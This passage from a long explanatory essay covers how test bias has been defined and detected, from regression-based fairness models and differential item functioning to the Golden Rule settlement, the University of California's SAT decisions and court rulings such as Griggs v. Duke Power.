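The college should accept an applicant when the expected value of doing so is above zero. This happens when p, the applicant's chance of success, is greater than C/(S + C), where S is the value of a success and C is the loss from a failure. If a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1, the cutoff is a 50% chance of success. The full proposal also assigns values to rejections, so a college can count it as a loss when it turns away someone who would have succeeded.

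The values can differ by group. At the invented college from the previous section, high scorers have an 80% chance of success and low scorers a 20% chance. If the college has room for everyone it wants and values a success from group B at 5 instead of 1, perhaps because the region has few doctors from that group, the cutoff for B falls to a 1/6 chance of success, or about 17%. All 80 of B's low scorers get in, and 64 of them fail. If it values such a success at 3, the cutoff is 25% and none of them get in. With a finely graded test, the change would be more gradual, but the value would matter just as much.

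One objection is that someone still has to choose between 3 and 5, and records of past students' grades don't contain that number. Petersen and Novick could reply that every selection rule already implies such numbers. A college with one cutoff for everyone treats a success as equally valuable in both groups, which may be right but is still a value judgment. Linn made a similar point in 1976, writing that "Values are implicit in the models."

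The reply has some merit, because openly stated values make a policy easier to criticize and to apply consistently. But officials must then say whether one group's success counts for more than another's, and people who disagree with their answer have no reason to accept the resulting calculation. A vaguer rule may attract wider support because each side can read its own values into it.

### The call for a moratorium

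While researchers compared formulas, the Association of Black Psychologists campaigned for the moratorium it had demanded in its petition. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the NAACP followed in 1974 with a resolution that called for a halt wherever tests "have not been corrected for cultural bias."

The committee that the American Psychological Association had appointed to respond published its report in 1975, with Cleary as lead author. The committee acknowledged that schools and employers misused tests, but it defended the tests as useful and pointed to studies in which scores predicted Black students' grades about as well as white students'. George Jackson, who replied for the Association of Black Psychologists, rejected the report as racist and said that a moratorium was no longer enough and the government should intervene.

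The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Suppose a school places a low-scoring child in a class that covers less material, and the child learns little there. The score predicted the result correctly, so a study of predictive bias would find nothing wrong. But the accurate prediction is part of the parents' complaint, because the school used it to decide how much to teach their child.

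Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist, was already notorious for a 1969 article that suggested genes might explain part of the gap in IQ between Black and white Americans. In his 1980 book *Bias in Mental Testing*, he concluded that the most widely used ability tests were not biased against American-born, English-speaking minorities. He cited evidence that scores predicted outcomes about equally well across groups, or predicted better outcomes for Black people than they went on to achieve, and that the tests had much the same internal structure in each group.

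Much of this evidence about prediction held up. Some testing specialists had expected that removing culturally biased content would eliminate the gap in scores and make the tests predict better, but it did neither. Jensen's conclusion was still narrower than many readers assumed, because an unbiased prediction doesn't show why groups differ. It doesn't favor a genetic explanation over one based on schools, income or discrimination. Jensen himself treated bias as a statistical matter and fairness as a question of values. Under that distinction, someone could accept every correlation in the book and still object to how employers used the tests.

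By 2001 Cole had worked on the problem for about three decades. In a retrospective that Hutchinson and Mitchell quote, she and Michael Zieky wrote that researchers had found "no generally agreed upon method" for telling whether a test is fair. They added that the profession and the general public often disagreed about what fairness meant. A psychologist might use the word for accurate prediction, and a parent for an equal chance to learn what was on the test. Measuring a test's predictive accuracy more precisely would not show whether students had that chance.

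### What the University of California found

The University of California later gathered far more evidence than Cleary had. In 2019 its faculty formed an 18-member task force on admissions tests at the request of the university's president, Janet Napolitano. The task force's report (UC Academic Senate, 2020) covered 90,504 students who entered from 2010 to 2012. It examined how much of the variation in first-year grades could be explained by high school grades, SAT scores or both.

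| Students | High school grades alone | SAT alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16% | 21% | 26% |
| Asian | 15% | 18% | 24% |
| Black | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 11% | 18% |
| Family income under $30,000 | 12% | 17% | 22% |
| Family income of $120,000 or more | 17% | 12% | 20% |

The task force found a result it called perhaps counterintuitive: the SAT was a better predictor than school grades for Black, Hispanic and low-income students, and a worse one for white and high-income students. Outcomes also differed widely by SAT score. Among students who scored below 700 out of 1600, 35% left after a year and only half graduated within seven years. Among those who scored above 1400, 3% left and 92% graduated.

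The percentages in the table measure only how closely grades follow scores within a group, so they don't show that the SAT was unbiased in Cleary's sense. Hispanic students' grades could follow their scores closely even if the common line predicted grades 0.3 points too high for all of them.

The task force also found that Black, Latino and Native American students made up 59% of California's high school graduates but 37% of the Californians the university admitted. It attributed about three-quarters of this 22-point gap to causes that came before the admissions decision. The most important was that many students had not completed the required high school courses. The remaining quarter, about 5.5 points, came from admissions decisions, in which test scores were one factor.

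Low scores alone rarely kept out students with strong grades. Of the more than 120,000 Californians who applied in 2018, only about 300 had grades well above average and SAT scores well below it, and the university admitted 84% of that group. Application readers saw each score next to the scores of other students at the applicant's school, so a 1200 could count for more from a struggling school than from a wealthy one. The test also helped some applicants. About a quarter of the Black, Latino and Native American students with a guaranteed place qualified through a formula that included their test scores and would not have qualified by class rank alone.

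These figures cover only people who applied. The task force acknowledged that it didn't know how many students with low scores had never applied. It also wrote that a test's ability to predict success could not settle whether the university should select students by predicted success. The university could use the same information to choose students, use it to find those who needed extra help, or not use it at all.

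### Why the Regents dropped the test anyway

The task force recommended keeping the SAT and the similar ACT until the university developed its own test, and the faculty's assembly endorsed the report 51 to 0. But on May 21, 2020, the Regents, who govern the university, voted 23 to 0 for a plan to phase the tests out (Gupta and Shapero, 2020, *SAT, ACT test scores no longer required in UC admissions process*).

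Napolitano had proposed the plan. According to the minutes published by the UC Regents (2020), she agreed with the faculty that admissions generally worked better with a test than without one. However, she doubted that what these particular tests added was worth the measures needed to offset their effect on some groups, and she saw this as a reason to look for a better test. The economist Julian Betts, a member of the task force, agreed that readers were compensating for the gap in scores, but he saw this as a reason to keep the test. He argued that the SAT did not reduce diversity, precisely because readers considered scores in context.

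One regent, Kieffer, said that the task force's finding of no bias in how admissions offices used the tests seemed to be an "inconvenient fact." He came to support the plan after hearing Napolitano explain it. Others disputed the evidence, so the vote was not purely a choice between values. Regent Ortiz Oakley said that decades of research tied the SAT most strongly to wealth, and that experts disagreed on whether it predicted success in college.

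Regent Park had a more basic objection. She thought a university should change its students' lives whatever their SAT scores, and she questioned a policy that relied so much on predicting how they would do. The provost, Michael Brown, agreed that a rich education should make tests less predictive. If a college taught weaker students so well that they caught up, the correlation between scores and grades would fall. A researcher might then report that the test had become less valid, even though the college had improved.

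PACE (2020), a California education research center, also published an outside critique of the report for the Regents, which argued that the recommendations were neither based on evidence nor likely to make admissions fairer. Patricia Gándara served on the task force and helped write the first draft of its report, but in *Why the University of California Should Not Reinstate the SAT/ACT for Admissions* she opposes bringing the tests back.

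### Where the SAT gets its predictive power

The most important statistical criticism came from Saul Geiser, the university's former research director. He called the claim that test scores beat high school grades "spurious," according to *Response to NYT Editorial* (2026) by FairTest, an advocacy group that opposes heavy reliance on tests. He blamed omitted variable bias, which arises when a statistical model leaves out a variable related to both the predictor and the outcome.

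Suppose students from well-funded schools score 100 points higher on the SAT and also earn better first-year grades, because their schools taught the material early. If researchers predict first-year grades from SAT scores alone, they will attribute the whole difference in those grades to the test. If they add school funding to the model, they will attribute some of the difference to funding instead. Adding funding reduces the predictive power of high school grades less than that of SAT scores, because every school has students at the top and bottom of its class.

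Jesse Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, had studied this problem with the university's data. In *College performance predictions and the SAT* (2004), he used a new method to estimate how much the SAT contributes to predictions of first-year grades, and got a figure about 20% smaller than the usual estimates. He also found that much of the test's predictive power came from its correlation with the demographic makeup of high schools. In 2020 he told the Regents that the SAT was like playing lacrosse, because both were signs of an advantaged background, and students from such backgrounds tend to get good grades.

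The task force reported that SAT scores also predicted grades among students with similar family incomes, and explained 17% of the variation in grades among the poorest. So the test can't be only a measure of income. But two students whose families each earn $25,000 may still have very different schools and parents with very different levels of education, so the comparison doesn't remove every advantage.

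The omission matters to a college that refuses to reward family background, because the score may reward it indirectly. A college that only wants to predict grades can ignore why the score predicts them. Rothstein objected that the SAT makes a measure the university wouldn't use openly look like merit. This objection is close to qualified individualism, extended from race and sex to wealth and its proxies. Geiser's criticism is statistical, but it settles the question only for people who share this view of what a college may reward.

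### Dartmouth and the return of required scores

Many private colleges made tests optional during the pandemic, and several later required them again, also citing fairness among their reasons. In January 2024, four Dartmouth professors reported that among the college's own students, SAT scores alone explained about 22% of the variation in first-year grades, high school grades alone about 9%, and the two together about 25%. They also found that hundreds of applicants from less advantaged backgrounds had withheld scores that would have helped them. A 1400 was low for Dartmouth but could be outstanding for the applicant's high school, and admissions officers could not give credit for a score they never saw. Dartmouth restored its testing requirement the next month.

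John Friedman of Brown University and two of the Dartmouth professors, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine, published a wider study the same month. It used records of students who entered several "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League and a few similarly selective universities) between 2017 and 2022. Among students with similar backgrounds, those with a perfect 1600 on the SAT earned first-year averages 0.43 points higher than those with 1200. The gap in first-year averages between students with high school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1 points. Students who had not submitted scores did about as well as those with scores around 1300.

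The paper also compared richer and poorer students with the same SAT score, the kind of comparison Cleary made. The poorer students did not earn higher college grades than the richer students, as would be expected if the test understated what poorer students could do.

These results are strong evidence about the most selective colleges and weaker evidence about others. Nearly everyone admitted to the most selective colleges has excellent high school grades, so the small differences in those grades can't predict much. At the University of California, where grades varied more, high school grades explained 16% of the variation in first-year grades, rather than 9%. The two studies also share authors and probably some students, so together they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be. At the Regents' meeting in 2020, Berkeley's chancellor, Carol Christ, cited a study of 33 test-optional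 colleges in which students who withheld their scores had similar grades and graduation rates to students who submitted them.

MIT had already restored its testing requirement in 2022. Brown, Harvard, Caltech, Stanford, Cornell and the University of Texas at Austin announced in 2024 that they would do the same, as did Yale, which also accepts some other exams. Princeton followed in 2025. Even so, more than 2,000 American colleges did not require scores from students entering in fall 2026.

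The requirement may return in California as well. In May 2026, more than 2,000 faculty members signed a letter asking for tests in admissions to STEM programs, and in June more than 900 in the humanities and social sciences signed a similar one. The Academic Senate is to make a recommendation by June 2027. Friedman and Rothstein both spoke to the Regents on November 17, 2026, according to *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026) in the Daily Bruin, UCLA's student newspaper. Friedman said that students with strong high school grades but low scores were more likely to struggle, and attributed the gaps in scores to unequal schools. "They are not biases in the test itself," he said. Rothstein answered that the SAT "derives its predictive power by measuring student background."

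By then the critics' argument had changed. Early critics feared that the SAT would predict lower grades for Black students than they went on to earn, but six decades of data have given that fear little support. Rothstein's objection doesn't depend on it. He accepts that the scores predict grades but objects to the reasons they do.

### Whether grades are a fair measure of success

Defenders of the test also had to give up a prediction. The task force had warned that without test scores, more students might leave after the first year and first-year grades might fall. Zinshteyn reports that graduation rates have since risen slightly, more students have returned for a second year, and average first-year grades have risen since 2021. The share of admitted students who were Black, Latino or Native American also rose between 2019 and 2025, from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley,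 according to figures Rothstein gave the Regents. A task force member had told the board in 2020 that dropping the test would probably not make the student body more diverse.

None of this shows what effect dropping the test had, because the pandemic disrupted high schools and colleges over the same years and the applicants changed too. Average grades are a particularly poor guide. If professors grade students against the rest of the class, the average can stay the same however well prepared the class is, and if they become more lenient, it can rise while students learn less. So the professors who signed the letters could be right that their students' mathematics and writing have become weaker, even though grades went up.

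High school grades have similar problems. The task force found that grading standards varied greatly between California schools and that grade inflation had made grades less useful for prediction, but Rothstein told the Regents that the differences between schools were minor. In Britain, teachers' assessments replaced exams when the pandemic led the government to cancel them. Semafor, a news site, cites a 2021 study that found that the switch favored children whose parents had university degrees.

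These definitions of fairness can't reveal a bias that the test and the criterion share. Suppose two groups of students are equally able, but both the SAT and college professors reward a style of writing that is common in one group's schools and rare in the other's. The second group would get lower scores and lower grades. One regression line might fit both groups perfectly, in which case the test would pass Cleary's check. Thorndike's and Cole's rules would not reveal the bias either, because they also define success by grades. Thorndike warned in 1971 that the discussion had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" criterion.

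A college could choose another criterion, but each has difficulties. Friedman told the Regents that test scores also predict income and employment after college, yet employers may discriminate, so earnings are no more certain to be fair than grades. Christ preferred timely graduation in a program that helps students reach their goals. The choice of criterion affects which predictor looks best. *Standardized College Entrance Exams* (2020), the UC Office of the President's summary of the task force's findings for the Regents, reports that test scores better predicted first-year grades, while high school grades were slightly better at predicting who would return for a second year and who would graduate.

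## Can bias be found by checking test questions one at a time?

The definitions from Cleary, Thorndike and Cole all depend on a criterion, which licensing exams usually lack. For example, no accepted measure exists of how well an insurance agent does the job. Developers can still check for bias one question at a time. The simplest check is to compare how often Black and white test takers answer a question correctly. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis makes the same comparison, but only between people with equal total scores. The two checks can lead a developer to opposite decisions about the same question.

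### The Golden Rule settlement

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the Illinois exam for insurance agents sued the state's insurance director and ETS, which had written the exam. They alleged that the exam discriminated against Black applicants and was unrelated to the job. The parties settled in November 1984, before trial. ETS paid no damages and admitted no guilt (Toch, 1984, *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*), but it agreed to assemble the exam in a new way for seven years.

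Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989), in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing*, describe the procedure. Within each content area, ETS had to classify a question as Type I if it met two conditions:

- At least 40% of Black test takers, of white test takers and of all test takers answered it correctly.
- The Black and white rates of correct answers differed by no more than 15 percentage points.

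All remaining questions were Type II. ETS had to use the Type I questions with the smallest gaps first, and could use Type II questions only when Type I ran out. A gap in favor of Black test takers counted the same as one in favor of white test takers. The 40% minimum excluded from Type I questions so hard that many people were probably guessing.

Both limits allowed for chance, because a question failed only if it missed the limit by a statistically significant amount. If 1,000 people answered a question and 10% of them were Black, the gap had to reach about 20 points for the question to fail.

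ETS also had to publish results by race, which it had not previously collected in Illinois. In the 1985 figures, 83% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. On the accident and health exam, the pass rates were 74% and 41%.

Golden Rule's chairman predicted that students taking the SAT would want similar safeguards. An ETS spokeswoman said the settlement had "zero legal significance," and its general counsel told Toch that inferring bias from unequal performance was "an unwarranted inferential leap." But within a year, legislators introduced bills based on the settlement in California, Massachusetts, New York, Texas and Wisconsin, according to a test critic quoted by Education Week (1985). In January 1987 the president of ETS, Gregory Anrig, wrote that he had "made a mistake" in approving the settlement. He objected that the procedure treated bias as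 the main cause of the gaps.

The settlement's defenders denied that it assumed anything about bias. Martin Shapiro, the psychologist who had helped Golden Rule design the settlement, argued that if two questions cover the same content at the same difficulty, there is no good reason to choose the one with the larger racial gap. FairTest's *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform* describes the resulting exam as "fairer, not easier." Shapiro's argument is strong if the two questions measure knowledge equally well, but matching them on content and average difficulty doesn't establish that they do.

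### What a raw gap measures

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 test takers, with 60 high scorers in A and 20 in B. In both groups, 80% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers answer a particular question correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 60, of whom 48 answer correctly | 20, of whom 16 answer correctly |
| Low scorers | 40, of whom 16 answer correctly | 80, of whom 32 answer correctly |
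| Everyone | 64% correct | 48% correct |

The gap is 16 points, so the question breaks a 15-point limit. (Under the settlement's allowance for chance, it would fail only if the same percentages came from many thousands of people.) Yet anyone in A has exactly the same chance of answering correctly as a person in B with the same score. The whole gap comes from the larger number of high scorers in A:

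raw gap = (0.60 − 0.20) × (high scorers' success rate − low scorers' success rate) = 0.40 × 40 points = 16 points.

The second factor makes a question useful, since a question that high and low scorers answer equally well reveals little about who knows the subject. If high scorers got another question right 65% of the time and low scorers 55%, the gap between the groups being compared for bias would be only 4 points. The two questions have similar average difficulty, so the settlement would favor this one, although it is much worse at distinguishing high scorers from low scorers. *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987), by Robert Linn and Fritz Drasgow, applied the settlement's procedures to SAT questions and concluded that the procedures were ineffective at finding biased questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid.

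The results in Illinois were better than this suggests. Between 1985 and 1987, the passing rate among Black candidates rose by more than chance would explain, while the rate among white candidates hardly changed. Shapiro and colleagues report that on the general part of the life insurance exam, the average gap per question was about 11 points on six older versions and 9 points on three new ones. Questions on the new versions were about as closely related to total scores as before. Shapiro's co-authors were Golden Rule's lawyers, so they had an interest in concluding that the exam's quality had not suffered, but they report that ETS thought so too.

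Illinois tried a mild form of the idea, however. ETS estimated that the "overwhelming majority" of existing questions already met the limits. It also gave its usual requirements priority over the ranking by racial gap. One of these, a minimum correlation between each question and the total score, would have kept out the weakest questions.

### Comparing people with equal scores

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people in different groups who know about the same amount have substantially different success on it. Their total score is the usual measure of how much they know. In *DIF Detection and Description*, Dorans and Holland (1992) distinguish DIF from impact, the raw difference between groups, and stress "the need to compare the comparable." ETS began using DIF analysis in 1987, in teacher exams and in insurance exams outside Illinois.

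One common way to calculate DIF is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which two statisticians published in 1959 for medical research. It has five steps:

1. Choose a reference group, such as white test takers, and a focal group, such as Black test takers. Sort everyone by total score.
2. At each score, count the reference group's right answers (a) and wrong answers (b), the focal group's right answers (c) and wrong answers (d), and the total number of people (n).
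3. Compare the odds of a right answer, which are a/b for the reference group and c/d for the focal group. Their ratio is ad/bc. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups do equally well at that score.
4. Combine the scores into one odds ratio, α = Σ(ad/n) ÷ Σ(bc/n), where Σ means "add up over all scores." Scores that many members of both groups earned count for more.
5. Convert the result to ETS's delta scale by calculating −2.35 × ln α, where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means no DIF, and a negative number means that the question is harder for the focal group than for reference-group members with the same scores.

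In the example, let A be the reference group. The top of the fraction is (48 × 4)/80 + (16 × 48)/120 = 2.4 + 6.4 = 8.8. The bottom is (12 × 16)/80 + (24 × 32)/120, which is also 8.8. So α is 1, and the question has no DIF despite its 16-point gap.

Now suppose the question uses an expression unfamiliar to many people in B, and only 12 of B's 20 high scorers and 20 of its 80 low scorers get it right. Then α is 12.8/5.8, or about 2.2, and the value on the delta scale is about −1.9.

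ETS sorts questions into three categories, which Zieky (2003), in *A DIF Primer*, defines as follows:

| Category | Rule on the delta scale, ignoring the sign | Odds ratio at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A, little or no DIF | Below 1.0, or not significantly different from 0 | 1.53 |
| B, small to moderate DIF | Everything between A and C | |
| C, the most DIF | At least 1.5, and significantly greater than 1.0 | 1.89 |

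A value of −1.5 means that if half the reference group at some score answers a question correctly, only about 35% of the focal group at that score does. The question with the unfamiliar expression would be in category B with 200 test takers, because its true value might well be below 1.0 in size. With 1,000 test takers in the same proportions, it would be in category C.

### When every question has the same bias

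On another hypothetical question, 18 of B's 20 high scorers and 46 of its 80 low scorers answer correctly, while A does as well as before, so 64% of each group gets it right. Under the settlement, ETS would choose this question first because there is no gap between the groups. But its value on the delta scale is about +1.7, so with enough test takers it would go into category C as unusually hard for members of A.

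The right method depends on why B has fewer high scorers. If its members know less of the subject, something unrelated to overall knowledge is helping them on this question. But if they know just as much and their scores on the other questions understate what they know, DIF analysis has flagged the only fair question on the test for removal.

That possibility is the main objection to matching people on total scores. Shapiro and colleagues imagined a test on which every question made one group score 10% lower than equally knowledgeable people in another group. Analysts who matched people by total score would then compare members of the first group with less knowledgeable members of the second. The matched people would do equally well on each question, so no question would show DIF.

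ETS's own researchers had acknowledged the difficulty. Frederic Lord wrote in 1980, about a related method, that the questions might be "all equally biased or, conceivably, equally unbiased." FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* quotes a 1987 ETS report in which William Angoff said matching test takers on the test's own score might be regarded as circular.

Zieky replies that ETS first removes questions with high DIF from the total score and then matches people again on the remaining questions. This keeps a few biased questions from distorting the matching, but it can't help when all the questions are biased to the same degree, because none of them would show high DIF and be removed.

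His other reply is more convincing. Test developers gather separate evidence that the total score measures what they claim, and the more they have, the safer it is to use the score for matching. For the SAT, that evidence includes college grades, which have given little sign that the scores understate what Black students know, although grades may share the test's bias. Shapiro and colleagues point out that licensing exams almost never have a trustworthy outside measure to check scores against, so the objection is hardest to answer for the kind of test that started the dispute.

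Raw gaps don't reveal a shared bias either. Undark's *Born of Eugenics, Can Standardized Testing Escape Its Past* recounts that Jay Rosner, a critic of the SAT, found that white students did better than Black students on every question but one in New York data from four SATs. He took this as a sign that something was wrong with the test, but white students would also do better on nearly every useful question if they had learned more of the material. And if every question had the same unfair gap, the settlement's ranking could not place one question above another.

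### The dispute over the SAT's hard questions

The most prominent dispute over differential item functioning (DIF) on the SAT began with *Correcting the SAT's Ethnic and Social-Class Bias* (2003), by Roy Freedle, a former ETS researcher. He compared Black and white students with equal total scores and found that white students tended to do better on easy verbal questions and Black students on hard ones. He suggested that easy questions rely on everyday expressions from the dominant white culture, while hard ones use words that students have to learn through study.

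Freedle proposed that colleges receive a second verbal score for minority students, the Revised SAT or R-SAT, based only on the harder half of the questions. He estimated that it would reduce the average gap between Black and white students by a third and raise some students' scores by 200 to 300 points.

ETS researchers found a mistake in Freedle's calculations. For each question, he divided the number of correct answers by the number of students who attempted it, leaving out everyone who skipped it or ran out of time. If only 50 of 100 students answer a question and 40 of them get it right, the success rate is 40%, but his method gives 80%. Dorans (2010), in *Unfair Treatment vs. Confirmation Bias*, reports that correct calculations greatly reduced the large differences Freedle had used to justify the new score. Dorans and Zeller (2004), in *Examining Freedle's Claims About Bias and His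 Proposed Solution*, also objected that his data were out of date because they came from tests that predated ETS's screening for DIF, which began on the SAT in the late 1980s.

Using only hard questions was also a problem. If a question is so hard that everyone guesses, the groups will do equally well on it, but their answers won't show what they know. Dorans compares this to a high jump with the bar at eight feet, where a school's best jumpers would do no better than anyone else. In one ETS analysis, the scores of Black test takers had a reliability of 0.83 on the hard half of the verbal test and 0.89 on an easy half of the same length.

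In *Unfair Treatment* (2010), Santelices and Wilson repeated Freedle's analysis with SATs from 1994 and 1999 and tried to address the technical criticisms of it. They found the same pattern on verbal questions for Black students but not, according to Inside Higher Ed, for Latino students. Inside Higher Ed also quotes their conclusion that the SAT "favors one ethnic group over another." The College Board replied that their findings were inconsistent and that their sample, drawn only from California, might be too narrow.

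The sample was small for this purpose. Dorans puts it at about 700 Black students for the 1994 test and 900 for the 1999 one. On the 1999 test, the correlation between a question's DIF and the share of all students who answered it correctly was −0.41 in one group of students and −0.14 in another, although both had answered the same questions. (A negative correlation means that easier questions tended to be relatively harder for Black students.)

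Dorans repeated the analysis with national data from 227,931 white and 28,753 Black students. He emphasized a correlation of −0.18, but he got it by measuring difficulty among Black students only. With the measure that Santelices and Wilson had used, the correlation in his table is −0.29, about halfway between their two results. So the pattern on the 1999 test was probably real. The pattern on the 1994 test may not have been, since he found a correlation of only −0.02 there, again using difficulty among Black students only.

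A correlation measures how consistent a pattern is but not how large its effect is, so Dorans has the stronger argument here. On a typical question in the 1999 test, Black students' success rate differed by about 3 percentage points from that of white students with equal scores, and the largest difference was 9 points. Ten questions with differences of 10 points in the same direction would change the average score by only one question. Of the 468 verbal questions in six SATs from 1999, 452 were in category A, 15 were in category B, and one, which favored Black students, was in category C.

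The pattern also could not show that Black students' total scores were too low. DIF analysis compares people with equal totals, so any disadvantage on the easy questions must be balanced by an advantage on the hard ones. Freedle believed the hard half was fairer, but someone who trusted the easy half could use the same numbers to argue that the scores were too high.

Santelices and Wilson (2015), in *The Revised SAT Score and Its Potential Benefits*, used college grades to test Freedle's belief. They calculated SAT and R-SAT scores for graduates of California public schools, some of whom had gone on to the University of California. The R-SAT was not significantly better than the SAT at predicting how students did in college, reducing overprediction or improving minority students' chances of admission. They still thought that Freedle's pattern existed but was less common than he had reported.

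### Why people still have to read the questions

Zieky, who worked at ETS, writes that no statistic can determine whether a question is biased. Suppose a mathematics test has many algebra questions and only a few on geometry. Two students with equal totals will know about the same amount of algebra, but one may know much more geometry. If one group has studied more geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF even though nothing is wrong with them.

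Whether a question is fair also depends on the purpose of the test. A question about breast cancer may be easier for women than for men with the same total score. It is fair on a licensing exam for nurses, because every nurse should know the answer, but it might not be fair on a test of general knowledge.

Some flags also occur by chance. If analysts test 100 fair questions and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, they should expect about five flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organization ACT, warns that when only about 5% of questions are flagged, many of the flags may be errors. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real DIF. The same would be true of an AI audit that used DIF to check its prompts or grader model.

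For these reasons, ETS doesn't automatically discard questions in category C. According to Zieky, a developer may put one in a test only if the test's content requirements can't be met without it and the cause of the DIF appears not to be bias. The developer must record the reason, and a second person has to agree. Sometimes ETS can calculate DIF only after people have taken the test. Reviewers who didn't work on the test, including some from outside ETS, then examine every category C question before anyone receives a score. ETS doesn't count any question they think may be unfair.

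Testing organizations also have people read the questions before there are any statistics, a step called sensitivity review. ETS formalized this process in September 1980. Typically, a panel with members of different races and both sexes checks each draft for anything that might be offensive or unfair to some group. In an arithmetic problem about a sailing race, a reviewer might ask the writer to replace the word "jib", since a student can be good at multiplication without knowing the names of sails. Reviewers can also object to an insulting passage that would never show up as DIF because it doesn't affect anyone's answers.

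DIF analysis also helps people write better questions. ETS found that questions about military subjects tended to be harder for women than for men with equal scores, so it tells writers to avoid those subjects in tests of general skills, though a test of American history still needs questions about wars.

Shapiro and colleagues had little faith in reading questions to find bias. They called sensitivity review a matter of each reviewer's opinion, and noted that linguists, insurance agents and test developers could all examine a question with a large racial gap and find nothing to explain it. Judges who later read test questions for signs of bias had no better method. ETS's rules partly answer this complaint by requiring developers to justify using a category C question. But a reviewer who can't explain why a question shows DIF must still decide whether to keep it.

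## What happened when courts and legislatures had to rule on biased tests?

Judges have to rule on the lawsuits before them, so they couldn't publish several definitions of fairness and leave the choice to someone else, as testing researchers could. From 1971 on, American courts, agencies and legislators decided which differences between groups mattered, who had to explain them and what an employer could do about them. They seldom cited Cleary, Thorndike or Cole, but they were in effect choosing among the researchers' definitions, and they did not all choose the same one.

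### Aptitude tests at a power plant

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees outside the labor department to have a high school diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. It soon let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed a short general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The passing scores were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

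Both requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Yet the trial court found that the company had not adopted the requirements in order to discriminate.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, without a dissent. Chief Justice Burger framed the question as whether an employer could require a diploma or a passing test score when neither was "shown to be significantly related to successful job performance" and both disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate. Duke Power had no evidence that either was related to performance. White employees hired before the diploma rule, many without diplomas, had continued to do their jobs well.

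This was the origin of disparate impact as a legal claim. Like testing specialists, the Court didn't accept a gap between groups as proof of bias. But it required an employer whose test produced a gap to show that the test was related to the job. An employer who could show this was allowed to keep using the test.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Court declined to read the same rule into the Constitution. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C., had failed a verbal test about four times as often as white applicants, but the Court held that the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination. Claims based only on unequal results would therefore depend on statutes and regulations, which Congress and federal agencies can change.

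### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court did not specify how large a gap between groups had to be before an employer had to justify a test. Four federal agencies addressed this in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, officials generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest rate for any group.

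Suppose an employer hired the way the invented college admitted students, accepting 60% of group A and 20% of group B. B's rate would be 33% of A's, far below the required 80%. To comply, the employer could raise B's rate to 48%. For every 100 applicants from B, it would then have to hire 28 low scorers as well as the 20 high scorers, and only about 45% of those 48 hires would succeed. Or it could cut A's rate to 25%. For every 100 applicants from A, it would then reject 35 high scorers, 28 of whom would have succeeded.

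The four-fifths rule is a relaxed version of the demand for equal selection rates, and it has some odd results. An employer that hires 7% of one group and 10% of another fails over a three-point gap, while one that hires 80% and 100% passes. The result also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. Acceptance rates of 90% and 98% easily satisfy the rule, but the first group's members are five times as likely to be rejected. The agencies could disregard a large gap based on very few people, or act on a smaller one that was statistically significant and practically important.

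Failing the rule didn't make a test unlawful. The employer could still defend it with a validation study, and the Guidelines recognized three kinds:

- A criterion-related study shows that scores predict performance on the job.
- A content study shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- A construct study shows that the test measures a trait that is important for the job.

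The invented test would easily pass a criterion-related study, but real studies were harder to carry out. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the Guidelines, counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study.

The Guidelines also asked employers to study, where feasible, whether a test was unfair to a group. Under their definition, using a test might be unfair if a group scored lower on it but the gap did not show up in job performance. That wording is closer to Thorndike's idea than to Cleary's, but the agencies called fairness "a developing concept" and did not commit to a formula.

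The Guidelines also did not settle which step of a hiring process should satisfy the four-fifths rule. In Connecticut, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor in a state agency. The state then promoted enough Black candidates from those who passed that 23% of all Black candidates were promoted, compared with 14% of all white candidates. The state argued that this final result was fair. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four, reasoning that promoting one Black employee did not help another who had failed an unjustified test.

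### Two judges and the same IQ tests

California schools used IQ tests to help decide which children to place in classes for the "educable mentally retarded", the official term at the time. Black parents in San Francisco sued in 1971. Robert Peckham, the federal judge who heard the case, noted in *Larry P. v. Riles* (Peckham, 1979) that Black children were about 10% of the state's students and 25% of the students in these classes. He described the classes as dead ends, where children learned little and seldom returned to regular classes.

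The schools relied mainly on the Stanford-Binet and Wechsler tests. The state argued that Black children scored lower because more of them were poor, and that schools did not place children on the basis of test scores alone, as Education Week reported. Peckham rejected both arguments. He found that the scores carried decisive weight even after the state required a fuller assessment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Larry P. v. Riles*, he also rejected genetic and socioeconomic explanations for the gap and found that the tests were probably culturally biased.

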